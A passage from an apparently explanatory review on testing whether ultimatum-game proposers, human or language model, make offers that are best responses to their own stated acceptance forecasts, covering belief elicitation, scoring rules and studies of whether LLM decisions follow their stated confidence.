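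Such inconsistencies were rare. Sixty-nine proposers had none and nine had only negligible ones, together making up 94 percent of proposers. About 90 percent of simulated proposers who chose at random failed the test, so it was not trivially easy to pass. Castillo and colleagues took these results as good support for their theory, in which proposers have orderly preferences and expect responders to have them too.

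Passing the test still does not reveal a proposer's motive, even with nine offers from each person. For nearly every subject, at least one set of preferences and beliefs explains all nine offers, and usually several do.

The researchers also collected forecasts after the games, and these varied widely. About 20 percent of subjects saw no chance that an offer of $10 out of $60 would be rejected, while 22 percent put the chance above 70 percent. Of the 83 subjects, 67 gave forecasts that fitted the theory's assumptions about responders.

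These forecasts are too coarse for calculating a best response. Subjects chose from five answers: 0 percent, 1–30 percent, 31–70 percent, 71–99 percent and 100 percent. A subject might tick 1–30 percent as the chance of rejection for a $20 offer and 31–70 percent for a $10 offer. She would then expect to earn between $28 and $39.60 from the $20 offer and between $15 and $34.50 from the $10 offer, so either could be better.

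### When offers changed but forecasts did not

A proposer who acts on her forecasts should change her offer when the forecasts change. *Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game* (Azar, Lahav and Voslinsky, 2015) followed 34 student proposers in Israel through five rounds. In each round, the proposer and a randomly chosen responder divided 50 shekels, about $14. After each offer, the proposer stated the smallest amount she believed the responder would accept. The researchers expected a rejection to raise this figure and the next offer to rise with it.

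After a rejection, proposers reportedly raised their next offer by 6 percentage points of the sum in one analysis and 15 in the other. The stated minimum fell by 0.2 or 2 points, depending on the analysis, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. If both results are correct, the proposers were responding to something that their stated forecasts did not capture.

The evidence for the rise in offers is weaker than the larger estimate suggests. That estimate (p = 0.001) did not adjust for how low the previous offer had been. Responders rejected only offers of 40 percent or less, and a proposer whose offers vary at random will usually follow an unusually low offer with a higher one, whether or not the responder rejects it. The estimate of 6 points did adjust for the previous offer, and it was not significant (p = 0.103). Only 21 rejections came early enough for another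 round to follow. By a rough calculation from the published p-values, the data could not rule out a rise of about 4 points in the stated minimum, which would be a large part of the rise in offers.

Azar and colleagues also suggested how a proposer could sensibly raise her offer without changing her stated estimate of responders' minimum demand. She might think that minimum demands are spread evenly between 16 and 22 shekels. She offers 22, and the responder refuses, so she widens the range to between 13 and 25. The average is still 19, so she may give the same estimate, but her best response has risen from 22 to 25. A full acceptance curve would show this change, which a single number cannot.

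The same weakness affects another of their findings. In 36 of the 170 offers, the proposer offered less than the minimum she had said the responder would accept, and 15 of the 34 proposers did so at least once. The researchers called these offers inconsistent but recognised that some might be deliberate gambles. A proposer might believe that 60 percent of responders would accept 5 shekels and that the other 40 percent would insist on 25. An offer of 5 then earns her 27 shekels on average, more than the 25 from an even split. If she reports the average minimum, which is 13, her offer of 5 will be classed as inconsistent even though it is her best response.

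For the same reason, the 75 offers above the stated minimum do not show that the proposers had a preference for fairness. Those proposers may have wanted the more demanding responders to accept too.

### How often people act on their stated forecasts

The link between forecasts and choices is hard to study in bargaining, partly because a fair-minded proposer can act on her forecasts and still not maximise her expected money. Economists have studied it more directly in *matrix games*, where two players choose at the same time and a table shows what each earns for every combination of choices. A player also states how likely the opponent is to choose each option, and the researcher checks whether the player's choice has the highest expected payoff given those probabilities. Someone choosing at random would pass this check half of the time with two options and a third of the time with three.

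In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had pairs of players repeat games with two options each. They collected forecasts during play and rewarded accuracy with a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula that makes reporting one's true belief the best strategy. They then compared these stated beliefs with the beliefs a researcher would infer from the opponent's past choices. According to Bellemare and colleagues, players were more likely to make a best response to their stated beliefs than to the inferred ones.

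A learning model that used the stated beliefs also outperformed two established models, one of which assumes that players repeat what has worked before. Nyarko and Schotter found that replacing stated beliefs with inferred ones could greatly change a model's estimates. This agrees with the Dutch result. However, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) showed in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* that asking for forecasts during a repeated game can itself change how people play.

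The link was weaker when people played each game only once. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), subjects played 14 different games with three options for each player. The 2004 version of the paper reported that subjects failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Random choice would have failed in two thirds of them, so the subjects' choices were related to their forecasts, but only loosely.

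Careless mistakes did not seem to be the whole reason. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model that allowed for noise in both choices and forecasts, and they still rejected the hypothesis that both reflected the same beliefs. Subjects appeared to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when they stated forecasts than when they chose. For example, a player might pick the option with the best average payoff without considering the opponent, and work out what the opponent is likely to do only when a researcher asks.

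A proposer in the ultimatum game could similarly offer half out of habit and then, when asked, reason that most responders would accept less. Her offer would be higher than the best response to her stated forecasts, even though she chose it without using those forecasts or thinking about fairness.

Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found a closer match between choices and stated beliefs in a similar experiment. His subjects, none of them economists, played ten games once each, again with three options per player, and 67.2 percent of their choices were best responses to their stated beliefs. An earlier version, *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* (Rey Biel, 2004), reported 73 percent for constant-sum games, in which the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

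Rey Biel gave three possible reasons for the difference from earlier work: social preferences, the way the experimenter presents the game, and the procedure for collecting beliefs. Social preferences matter because these studies define a best response in terms of money, so a player who gives up some money to increase the total for both players counts as inconsistent, even if she has used her forecast correctly. This reason for departing from the best response applies in the ultimatum game, where a rejection destroys the whole sum, but not in a constant-sum game, where nobody can increase the total.

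The difficulty of the game may also matter. Wolff and Folli (2024) note that the share of best responses varies substantially across studies and that the games differ in complexity. Their explanation is that complex games make people less certain of their beliefs, and that uncertain beliefs influence choices less. They see no reason why complexity alone should make people ignore their beliefs. Their experiment directly varies how uncertain people are about their beliefs.

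If they are right, a one-shot ultimatum game is a demanding case. The Dutch proposers had never played the game and had to forecast how strangers would react to eight different offers, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. Even in Rey-Biel's simpler games, about a third of choices were not best responses to the player's own forecasts. A single offer above the best response is therefore weak evidence that a person is being fair. If a person consistently offers more than the best response and rarely less, a loose connection between forecasts and choices is a less plausible explanation, unless habit or some other influence pushes offers upwards.

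## How to ask for the forecast

In the experiment by Bellemare and colleagues, the wording of the question changed the forecasts enough to change which offer counted as a best response. The timing of the question, any payment for accuracy, and the description of the responder can also matter. Nearly all the evidence on these choices comes from experiments with people, and only part of it applies to language models.

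### What to ask

To calculate a best response, a researcher needs the proposer's estimate of the chance of acceptance for every offer that might beat the actual one. With 10 units to divide and whole-unit offers, asking about every possible offer takes 11 questions. Some can be skipped. For example, a proposer who offers 5 and gives it more than an 80 percent chance of acceptance expects more than 4 units on average, so she cannot do better by offering 6, which would leave her at most 4. But asking only about offers up to 5 might suggest to the proposer that higher offers are unreasonable, and the extra questions take little effort, especially with a language model.

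A shorter option is to ask only about the offer the proposer made, but this leaves out the lower offers, where the optimist and the pessimist in the earlier example disagreed.

Azar and colleagues asked for the lowest amount the responder would accept, which reduces the whole curve to one number. Asking how likely each possible minimum is would recover the curve. Suppose a proposer gives probabilities of 15, 30, 25, 20 and 8 percent to minimums of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units. The running totals are the optimist's forecasts: 15 percent for an offer of 1, 45 percent for an offer of 2, and so on up to 98 percent for an offer of 5. This method assumes that anyone who accepts an offer would also accept a larger one. Many Dutch responders violated that assumption by refusing very generous offers, but this matters little when the researcher is looking for a better offer below one half.

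A proposer can also predict how many people in a group will accept. Schlag and Tremewan (2020), in *Simple Belief Elicitation*, tested a method based on frequencies. Subjects found it easier to understand than the Karni method, a popular alternative. The frequency method gives bounds on a belief instead of a single figure.

Suppose a proposer wins a prize for correctly guessing how many of 10 responders will accept an offer of 4. Her best guess is the number she thinks is most likely. If she thinks each responder accepts independently with the same probability, a guess of 8 implies that she puts this probability between 8/11 and 9/11, or about 0.73 and 0.82. The offer is worth between 4.36 and 4.91 units to her. If she guesses that all 10 would accept an offer of 5, that offer is worth between 4.55 and 5.00. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from her guesses which offer is better. With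 100 responders, the bounds on each probability would be only about 1 percentage point apart.

A language model can fill in the whole curve in one reply or answer about each offer in a fresh context. In one reply, the model can make its later numbers fit its earlier ones, so a smooth curve may reflect only what such tables usually look like. Separate answers avoid this, though they may produce a curve that dips, such as a 75 percent chance of acceptance for an offer of 3 and 70 percent for an offer of 4. Such a dip helps the researcher estimate how noisy the forecasts are.

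### Paying for accuracy

Economists often pay people for accurate forecasts. In the survey *A penny for your thoughts*, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2025) describe the paid methods as risky choices that encourage truthful reporting. The best-known payment formula is the *quadratic scoring rule*. If r is the proposer's stated probability of acceptance and the maximum payment is 1, she receives

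1 − (1 − r)² if the responder accepts, and 1 − r² if the responder rejects.

Suppose she really believes that the chance of acceptance is 0.8. Her possible reports then earn the following:

| Stated probability | Payment if accepted | Payment if rejected | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | **0.84** |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
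| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Reporting the truth earns the most for any belief p, because the expected payment is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it disappears when r equals p. Without the squares in the payment rule, the proposer would receive r after an acceptance and 1 − r after a rejection. If her belief were 0.8, her best report would then be 1.0, which would earn 0.80 on average, while the truth would earn 0.68.

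The proof assumes the proposer maximises her expected payment. A risk-averse proposer may prefer to report 0.7, which raises her payment after a rejection from 0.36 to 0.51 and lowers it after an acceptance by only 0.05. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) stress this limit of traditional scoring rules in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* and show how to correct for people's attitudes to risk.

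Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) avoids this problem by rewarding forecasts with chances to win a fixed prize. In the simplest version, the payments in the table become probabilities of winning, so a report of 0.8 gives a 96 percent chance of the prize after an acceptance and 36 percent after a rejection. Anyone who wants the highest overall chance of winning should report their true forecast, whatever their attitude to risk.

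People often don't report the probability they believe under this rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it on students in Pittsburgh. A computer chose between a red and a blue urn, and the instructions gave the probability of red. The students only had to report that probability for a chance at $8. Those who saw how each report affected their chance of winning gave a different number 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for those who knew only that accuracy gave them the best chance of the prize.

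When the true probability was 20, 30, 70 or 80 percent, 53 percent of the first group's reports were wrong, and wrong reports fell between the truth and 50 percent more often than between the truth and the nearest extreme. Some students explained afterwards that reporting 50 percent guaranteed a 75 percent chance of the prize. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced the rate of wrong reports to 32.5 percent, still above the rate without any numbers. A later *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed that the errors leaned towards 50 percent.

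A small pull of this kind can make a selfish proposer look generous. The pessimist in the earlier example gave an offer of 5 a 98 percent chance of acceptance and an offer of 4 a 75 percent chance. If he reports 88 percent for the offer of 5, his chance of winning the forecasting prize falls by only 1 percentage point. But the offer of 5 then appears to earn 4.40 units, less than the 4.50 from the offer of 4, so his offer of 5 appears to have a surplus of 1 unit.

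Danz and colleagues also showed that such distortions can reverse a conclusion about motives. They repeated a well-known experiment in which men entered competitions more often than women, partly because men were more overconfident. They found the same pattern when subjects weren't shown the numbers behind the payment for their forecasts. When subjects saw the numbers, men still competed more, but the gap in confidence disappeared from the forecasts and no longer helped explain the choices. A researcher who pays human proposers would therefore do better to tell them that accuracy maximises their chance of a prize, and give the formula only to those who ask, as one of the 60 students in the group without the numbers did.

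The reason for using a scoring rule is much weaker with a language model. The proof assumes that the forecaster wants the payment, but a model that reads about an $8 prize in a prompt never receives it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions in medical cases. They consider it hard to justify assuming that a model has any specific preferences, and hard to offer it a credible incentive in a simulation.

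The promise of a prize may still change the model's answer, since it is part of the prompt. The model may reason for longer, or write what people in its training data tend to write when money is at stake, which could include cautious forecasts near 50 percent. A developer could make the reward real by training the model on its forecasting scores, but that would change the model whose offers the researcher wanted to explain. It seems better to ask plainly for the most accurate estimate, and to describe a payment in some runs to see whether the forecasts change.

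### Paid and unpaid forecasts compared

Researchers disagree about whether payment improves even people's forecasts. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, compared five paid methods with unpaid questions in a simple two-player game. Unpaid forecasts matched what other players did as well as paid ones, and they did as well on a check of whether the stated chances of an event and its opposite added up to one. But they predicted the forecaster's own choices less well. The working paper of the same name reports no differences among the five paid methods.

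Danz and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that paid methods are better. But Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) reviewed the literature and concluded that complex methods with strong theoretical support do not systematically outperform unpaid questions. The research blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports a similar result from an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon.

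The most relevant of Trautmann and van de Kuilen's tests here seems to be whether forecasts predict the forecaster's own choices, because a best response is supposed to follow from the proposer's own forecasts. But forecasts can match choices for several reasons. Payment may make people recall the belief they acted on, or it may make them think harder about both tasks. A proposer who invents forecasts to justify her offer would also produce a perfect match. A researcher testing a language model therefore shouldn't pick the wording that makes offers and forecasts agree best, because that would favour the wording that makes a preference for fairness hardest to detect.

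### Before or after the offer

When a researcher asks how the responder will react, a proposer who might have offered half without much thought may start working out the answer. Yamin and colleagues cite Croson (2000) and Blanco and colleagues (2010) for the point that asking people about their beliefs can "contaminate" what they do next. The Dutch researchers avoided this by collecting the offers before asking about beliefs.

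But proposers asked in that order may adjust their forecasts to justify their offers. Bauer and Wolff (2018) study this after-the-fact rationalisation in stated beliefs, along with wishful thinking and the tendency to expect others to behave like oneself. They find that ignoring these biases typically makes players look more strategic than they are. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who offers 5 because she likes equality might afterwards lower her forecast for an offer of 4 from 90 to 80 percent, which is enough to remove the surplus in the optimist's case.

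Both risks may be larger with a language model, because its earlier answer is in its context when it writes the next one. If the forecasts come first, the model can multiply them by the money it would keep and make the offer with the highest product, and the experiment would then measure how well it does arithmetic on request. If the offer comes first, the model can write forecasts that fit the offer.

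Yamin and colleagues avoid both problems by asking for the belief and the action in separate contexts, which is impossible with a person, who remembers the first question. But the two answers may then come from different reasoning. A model may choose its offer by what seems polite and base its forecast on published experiments. Similarly, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's subjects seemed to think about their opponents more when forecasting than when choosing. Separate contexts also make it unclear which forecast belongs to which offer when both vary between runs.

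A researcher can measure these effects by running four versions of the experiment: the offer alone, the forecast alone, the forecast followed by the offer, and the offer followed by the forecast. If the model offers 5 on average when asked only for an offer, but 4 after stating its forecasts, then asking for the forecasts has changed the behaviour they were meant to explain. If the model's average forecast that an offer of 4 will be accepted is 90 percent when collected alone, but 78 percent after it has offered 5, the model is probably justifying its offer. In that case the forecasts collected alone are safer to use, although the researcher can compare them with the offers only on average, not run by run.

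The researcher can also let the model write some reasoning about the game, then copy the conversation and ask for the offer in one copy and the forecasts in the other. Both answers then follow from the same written reasoning, and neither can influence the other. This works only if the reasoning stops before the model settles on an offer. Asking for reasoning may also change the offer.

### Hedging between the two payments

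Human proposers who are paid for both the offer and the forecast can also use one payment to insure against the other. Suppose a proposer offers 5 and believes it has a 90 percent chance of acceptance. She also receives up to 5 units under the quadratic rule for her forecast about this offer. If she reports 90 percent, she earns 9.95 after an acceptance and 0.95 after a rejection. If she reports 70 percent, she earns 9.55 after an acceptance and 2.55 after a rejection. The false report costs her 0.20 units on average but nearly triples her earnings after a rejection, so a cautious person may well choose it.

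This kind of hedging lowers the proposer's stated chance that her actual offer will be accepted. Lower offers then look better by comparison, so she seems to have given up more money than she thought. She might also hedge with the offer itself, choosing a safer split than she would without the second payment.

The usual remedy for hedging is to pay for just one decision, chosen at random after the subject has made them all. A payment for a good forecast then can't make up for a rejected offer. Danz and colleagues paid for one of three guesses in each of two randomly chosen rounds out of ten. With a language model, the researcher can leave out any mention of payment for the forecast. The model never receives money, so it has no earnings to protect, but a prompt that describes both payments could lead it to imitate a person who hedges.

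### Who the responder is

Many prompts refer only to "the other player", so a model has to infer who that is, and its best response can depend heavily on the answer. Gemma, for example, accepted almost any offer as a responder. If it accurately forecast the responses of a copy of itself, an offer of 5 out of 10 would be far above its best response. If it forecast a person's responses instead, the same offer might not exceed its best response.

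Telling the model that the responder is human is still not enough, because people may treat an offer from a machine differently. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to rate how socially appropriate actions were in the dictator and ultimatum games. In one version a person acted, and in the other a language model acted on a person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus for giving the most common answer, so their ratings reflect what they thought others would approve of.

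In the dictator game, participants rated offers from machines as less appropriate than the same offers from people. In the ultimatum game, they thought it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a person's. These are judgements about norms, not rejection rates. But Niszczota and Antoniou also cite two 2025 studies in which people behaved differently towards AI. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study demanded more when a language model made the offer, and those in Borthakur and colleagues' study were more likely to reject a disadvantageous offer from an AI system than from a human.

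A model may therefore be right to forecast more rejections than a human proposer would. If people accept 90 percent of offers of 4 out of 10 from other people but 80 percent from machines, and accept nearly all even splits from either, then a human proposer does better by offering 4 and a machine by offering 5. So the prompt has to specify whether the responder knows that a model is making the offer, and whether the model is bargaining for a person or for itself.

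Niszczota and Antoniou found no similar penalty when the machine was the responder. Participants considered a machine's rejection no less appropriate than a person's. A proposer could therefore reasonably expect a model to refuse a bad offer on its user's behalf, though Gemma's leniency shows that a particular model may not. If the responder is a model, the prompt should state its name and version and include any instructions the model has received.

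The offer and forecast questions should also refer to the same responder. According to Bauer and Wolff, people report different beliefs about their matched partner than about a random other person. The difference disappeared when Bauer and Wolff corrected for the biases they had estimated. A researcher who asks a model to make an offer to "your partner" and then asks how many out of 100 people would accept it may get a similar discrepancy. Using the same description in both questions is simpler than correcting for a discrepancy later.

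### Checking the answers

A researcher can check a model's forecast by asking for the chance of acceptance in one set of conversations and the chance of rejection in another, since the two should sum to 100 percent. Suppose the model gives an offer of 4 a 90 percent chance of acceptance and a 20 percent chance of rejection. These sum to 110 percent, so the chance of acceptance could be 90 or 80 percent, and whether the optimist's offer of 5 is a best response depends on which is used. Asking for both in one reply would tell the researcher little, because the model can subtract its first answer from 100.

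The researcher can also check the forecast by rewording the question, such as by listing the offers from high to low instead of low to high, describing a split by what the proposer keeps instead of what the responder gets, or asking for a number out of 100 people instead of a percentage. These changes should not affect the forecast much. If they do, the researcher should calculate the best response separately for each version, as with forecasts that vary from run to run.

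The urn experiment suggests a test of whether a model can report a probability. The researcher tells the model that 80 of the last 100 responders accepted an offer of 4 and that the next responder will be drawn at random from the same group, then asks for the chance that this responder accepts. The answer should be 80 percent. If the model answers 70 percent, or its answer changes when the question mentions rejection, its forecasts for unfamiliar responders are probably distorted in the same way. A correct answer rules out only this fault, because the model only had to repeat a number, not form a belief of its own.

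### Scoring forecasts against real responders

The test works even if the forecasts are inaccurate. Comparing them with how partners actually behave shows whether they are at all realistic and how far the subjective best response is from the objective one.

The usual measure is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with acceptance counted as 1 and rejection as 0. Statisticians call its average the *Brier score*, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster always gives an offer the probability q, and responders accept it at the rate a, the average score is

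(q − a)² + a(1 − a).

The second part is the same for every forecaster, because nobody can know in advance what each responder will do. Including it can make a less accurate forecast look better than a more accurate one. For an offer of 450 points, the estimated Dutch belief was a 54.3 percent acceptance rate, and the true rate was 93 percent. For an offer of 300, the belief was 41.9 percent and the true rate was 32 percent. The average scores are 0.215 and 0.227, so the first forecast looks slightly better, although it was off by 39 percentage points and the second by only 10. Without the second part, the scores are 0.150 and 0.010.

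To calculate this, the researcher needs the acceptance rate at every offer, including offers that proposers rarely make. For human responders, the strategy method provides these rates. For a model responder, the researcher can present each offer many times in fresh contexts, with the same instructions and temperature as in the game. If the true rate is 90 percent, 100 runs estimate it with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The responders must also fit the description in the forecast question. Acceptance rates from games between people are the wrong standard if the model was forecasting how people would treat an offer from an AI system.

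Squared error weights mistakes about every offer equally, but only some mistakes cost the proposer money. The researcher can therefore also calculate how much less the best offer under the forecasts earns, at the true rates, than the objective best response. The Dutch belief about an offer of 450 points was far too low, but 450 was still the best offer given those beliefs, so the mistake would have cost a selfish proposer nothing. If a model had the pessimist's forecasts but faced responders who behaved as the optimist expects, its forecasts would be wrong by at most 20 percentage points for any offer up to 5. It would offer 5 when 4 was best and lose 0.50 units a game.

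## Whether a model's stated probability is the one it acts on

A model may accurately forecast how often responders accept each offer but not use the forecast to choose its own offer. The best response calculated from the forecast would then be correct but wouldn't explain the model's behaviour. Researchers have begun to test how closely language models' decisions follow their stated probabilities, mostly in medical and forecasting tasks, and the results differ a good deal between models.

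### Accuracy, coherence and action guidance

A stated probability is *accurate* if it is close to responders' actual acceptance rate. It is *coherent* if it is consistent with the model's other stated probabilities, and *action-guiding* if the model's choices depend on it.

The test of offers depends most on whether the model acts on the forecast it states. An offer can be a best response even to a badly wrong forecast, but the forecast can't explain the offer if the model never used it.

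A model's confidence can match its success rate even if the model doesn't act consistently on that confidence, and vice versa. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) measured both in seven models. The rank correlation between the two averaged only 0.17 across their experiments, though a correlation based on seven models is a rough estimate at best.

According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, every model tested was overconfident about its own success, but most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. An acceptance curve with the same fault would rise in the right places but be too high, which can change the best response. If the pessimist in the earlier example added 10 percentage points to each of his acceptance forecasts, capped at 100 percent, his best response would fall from 5 to 4.

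Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's reported confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. This is another reason for caution about forecasts a model gives after making its offer, since they may partly reflect its commitment to that offer.

### Forecasts that contradict one another

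A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that if a forecaster accepts bets in either direction at their stated probabilities, an opponent can build a Dutch book exactly when those probabilities are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this result in *Dutch Books for Language Models* to test 15 models on forecasts of daily stock returns.

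In one case, a model gave a 40 percent chance that a stock would fall by up to one standard deviation, a 38.33 percent chance that it would rise by less than one, and an 81.67 percent chance that either would happen. The first two probabilities add up to only 78.33 percent. An opponent can therefore buy a one-dollar bet on each small move for 78.33 cents in total and sell a one-dollar bet on the combined event for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel out whatever the stock does, so the opponent keeps 3.3 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

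The profit per dollar also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Here, raising each of the first two forecasts by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by 1.1 would make them coherent, and any other fix would change at least one forecast by at least that much.

Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session. The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, needed an average correction of 0.2 percentage points, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, needed almost 20. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. The verdict on the optimist's offer of 5 would be unaffected by a correction of 0.2 points but worthless if the correction were 20 points.

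GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs to 95 percent of the questions, so random variation explained little of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt made the incoherence worse, and a note saying that the asker's gut feeling was around 70 percent was among the most harmful. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. An acceptance curve written in one reply may likewise look coherent because the model gives all its estimates together.

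In the ultimatum game, an acceptance curve cannot be incoherent by itself, because a responder could accept 3 and refuse 4, so any set of acceptance probabilities fits some population of responders. To check coherence, a researcher has to add questions that link the offers. Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance that the responder would accept both 3 and 4, and a 10 percent chance that they would accept 4 but reject 3. Its forecast for an offer of 4 should then be 80 percent. If it states 90 percent, the researcher has two values for the probability that determines whether the optimist's offer of 5 is a best response.

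Even perfect coherence would not show that the model uses its forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent. They treat coherence as a property of a model's answers, which may not correspond to anything it believes.

### Decisions that contradict the forecast

The simplest way to test whether a model acts on its stated probability is to tell it what each outcome is worth and compare its choice with the best choice given that probability. Pal and colleagues did this with questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked each model how confident it was that an event would happen, then showed it a market price and asked it to bet part of $100, in line with its beliefs, to maximise a specified measure of utility.

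No model bet on the right side of the market, given its own confidence, more than 79 percent of the time. Some strong models, including the GPT models, bet on the wrong side in most cases. They understood the basic task, since GPT-4o and both versions of Gemini 2.5 had bet perfectly on a fair coin at unfair odds. Their bets also stayed stable when the researchers changed the utility measure, so random choice doesn't explain the errors well either.

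A model might mistakenly bet on the more likely outcome regardless of the price. If it thinks an event is 70 percent likely, and a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens costs 80 cents, it should bet against the event, but a model making this mistake would bet on it. The coin toss could not reveal this habit because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. A proposer with the same habit would choose the offer it thought responders were most likely to accept, without considering how much it kept, and would therefore look generous.

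In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models also fail to account for the penalty for a wrong answer. Ten models could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty that the researchers varied from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least 10/11, or about 91 percent.

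The models kept answering nearly everything as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, the share of decisions that agreed with the model's own confidence ranged from 12 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode to 62 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to use their confidence made almost no difference. Yet all ten would have scored better if a simple program had used their stated confidence to decide whether to answer. Their confidence was therefore informative, but they answered out of habit instead of acting on it. Models may also offer half out of habit, regardless of the probability of rejection they state.

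Both experiments assume that the model's goal is to earn the points or dollars in the prompt. If it isn't, a choice that conflicts with the stated payoffs may still be sensible given the model's forecast. A researcher studying fair offers can't make this assumption, because the research is meant to find out what the proposer's goal is.

### A test that leaves the model's preferences open

In the study mentioned earlier, Yamin and colleagues tested stated beliefs without assuming what the model wants. They gave a model a description of a patient and asked for the probability of a particular condition. In a separate context, they gave it the same description and asked for a decision: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. They then compared the probability and the decision with the patient's true state, which the model never saw.

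If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, it should meet two conditions. One is *sufficiency*, which means that once a researcher knows the stated probability, also knowing the decision should not help them predict whether the patient is ill. Among patients to whom the model gives a 30 percent chance of heart disease, it may diagnose some and not others because its choices are partly random. But if 45 percent of those it diagnoses have the disease, compared with only 20 percent of the rest, the model must have used information about these patients that its stated probability does not reflect.

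Sufficiency does not require the forecast to be accurate. Perhaps 60 percent of the patients in this group are really ill. If the model's decisions depend only on its mistaken belief and on chance, the proportion who are ill will still be the same among the patients it diagnoses and those it doesn't.

The other condition is *monotonicity*. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model should move towards decisions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. A researcher doesn't know in advance where deferring belongs on this scale, so the test looks for any position that works. It might give a diagnosis of illness a value of 1, a diagnosis of health 0 and deferring 0.4. Suppose that in the fifth of cases with the lowest stated probabilities, the model diagnoses illness 10 percent of the time, diagnoses health 80 percent of the time and defers 10 percent of the time. The average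 value is 0.14. In the next fifth, the shares are 20, 50 and 30 percent, and the average rises to 0.32. If some set of values makes the average rise through all five groups, the choices are monotone.

Neither condition depends on how much weight the model gives to a missed illness compared with a false alarm. A cautious doctor and a bold one act differently when the probability is 30 percent, but both should base their decisions on that figure. The conditions follow for any agent that roughly maximises expected utility, including one that chooses by the logit rule or one that weighs its goals against a default way of behaving. Yamin and colleagues also proved a converse, that if the choices meet both conditions, some agent of this broad kind could hold the stated belief and produce the same data.

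The method requires that the agent's utility depend only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill, not on anything else in the description. Otherwise, a researcher could explain any pattern of choices as a preference for treating certain patients in certain ways, without referring to the agent's beliefs.

A fair-minded proposer can therefore pass this test of beliefs and still offer more than the best response in money. This test should come before the comparison with the best response, because the surplus over the best response means little if the forecast is unrelated to the offer.

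### Results in four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used real records for structural heart disease and diabetes, and cases generated from an expert's statistical models for fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency condition. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted the patient's true state from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced prediction error on average, and the number of tasks in which choices clearly rose with the stated probability.

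| Model | Average reduction in error | Tasks with strictly monotone choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The averages for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are small, so Yamin and colleagues concluded that the strongest models' stated probabilities are imperfect but informative. However, there were some large failures that the averages don't show. In the heart disease task, the decision reduced the error by 10 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

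Choices were strictly monotone in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the data could not rule out that choices stayed level somewhere as the stated probability rose. Only Llama 4 Scout in the fever task clearly violated the condition. No model was strictly monotone in the diabetes task.

A model can fail sufficiency without hiding anything, for example by rounding its probabilities to the nearest 10 percent. Among patients reported at 30 percent, those with an unrounded probability of 34 percent would be somewhat more likely both to be ill and to receive a diagnosis. Rescaling the stated probabilities to match the true illness rates did not remove the failures, so miscalibration does not explain them.

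When the researchers told models that their answers would receive a squared-error score, the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as little as when the same question was asked again, but Llama's changed considerably more. The researchers also compared each model's overall probability of illness with the average implied by its separate forecasts for different kinds of patient. Models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this comparison, so checking whether a model's forecasts are coherent does not replace testing whether it acts on them.

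### One belief behind sixteen answers

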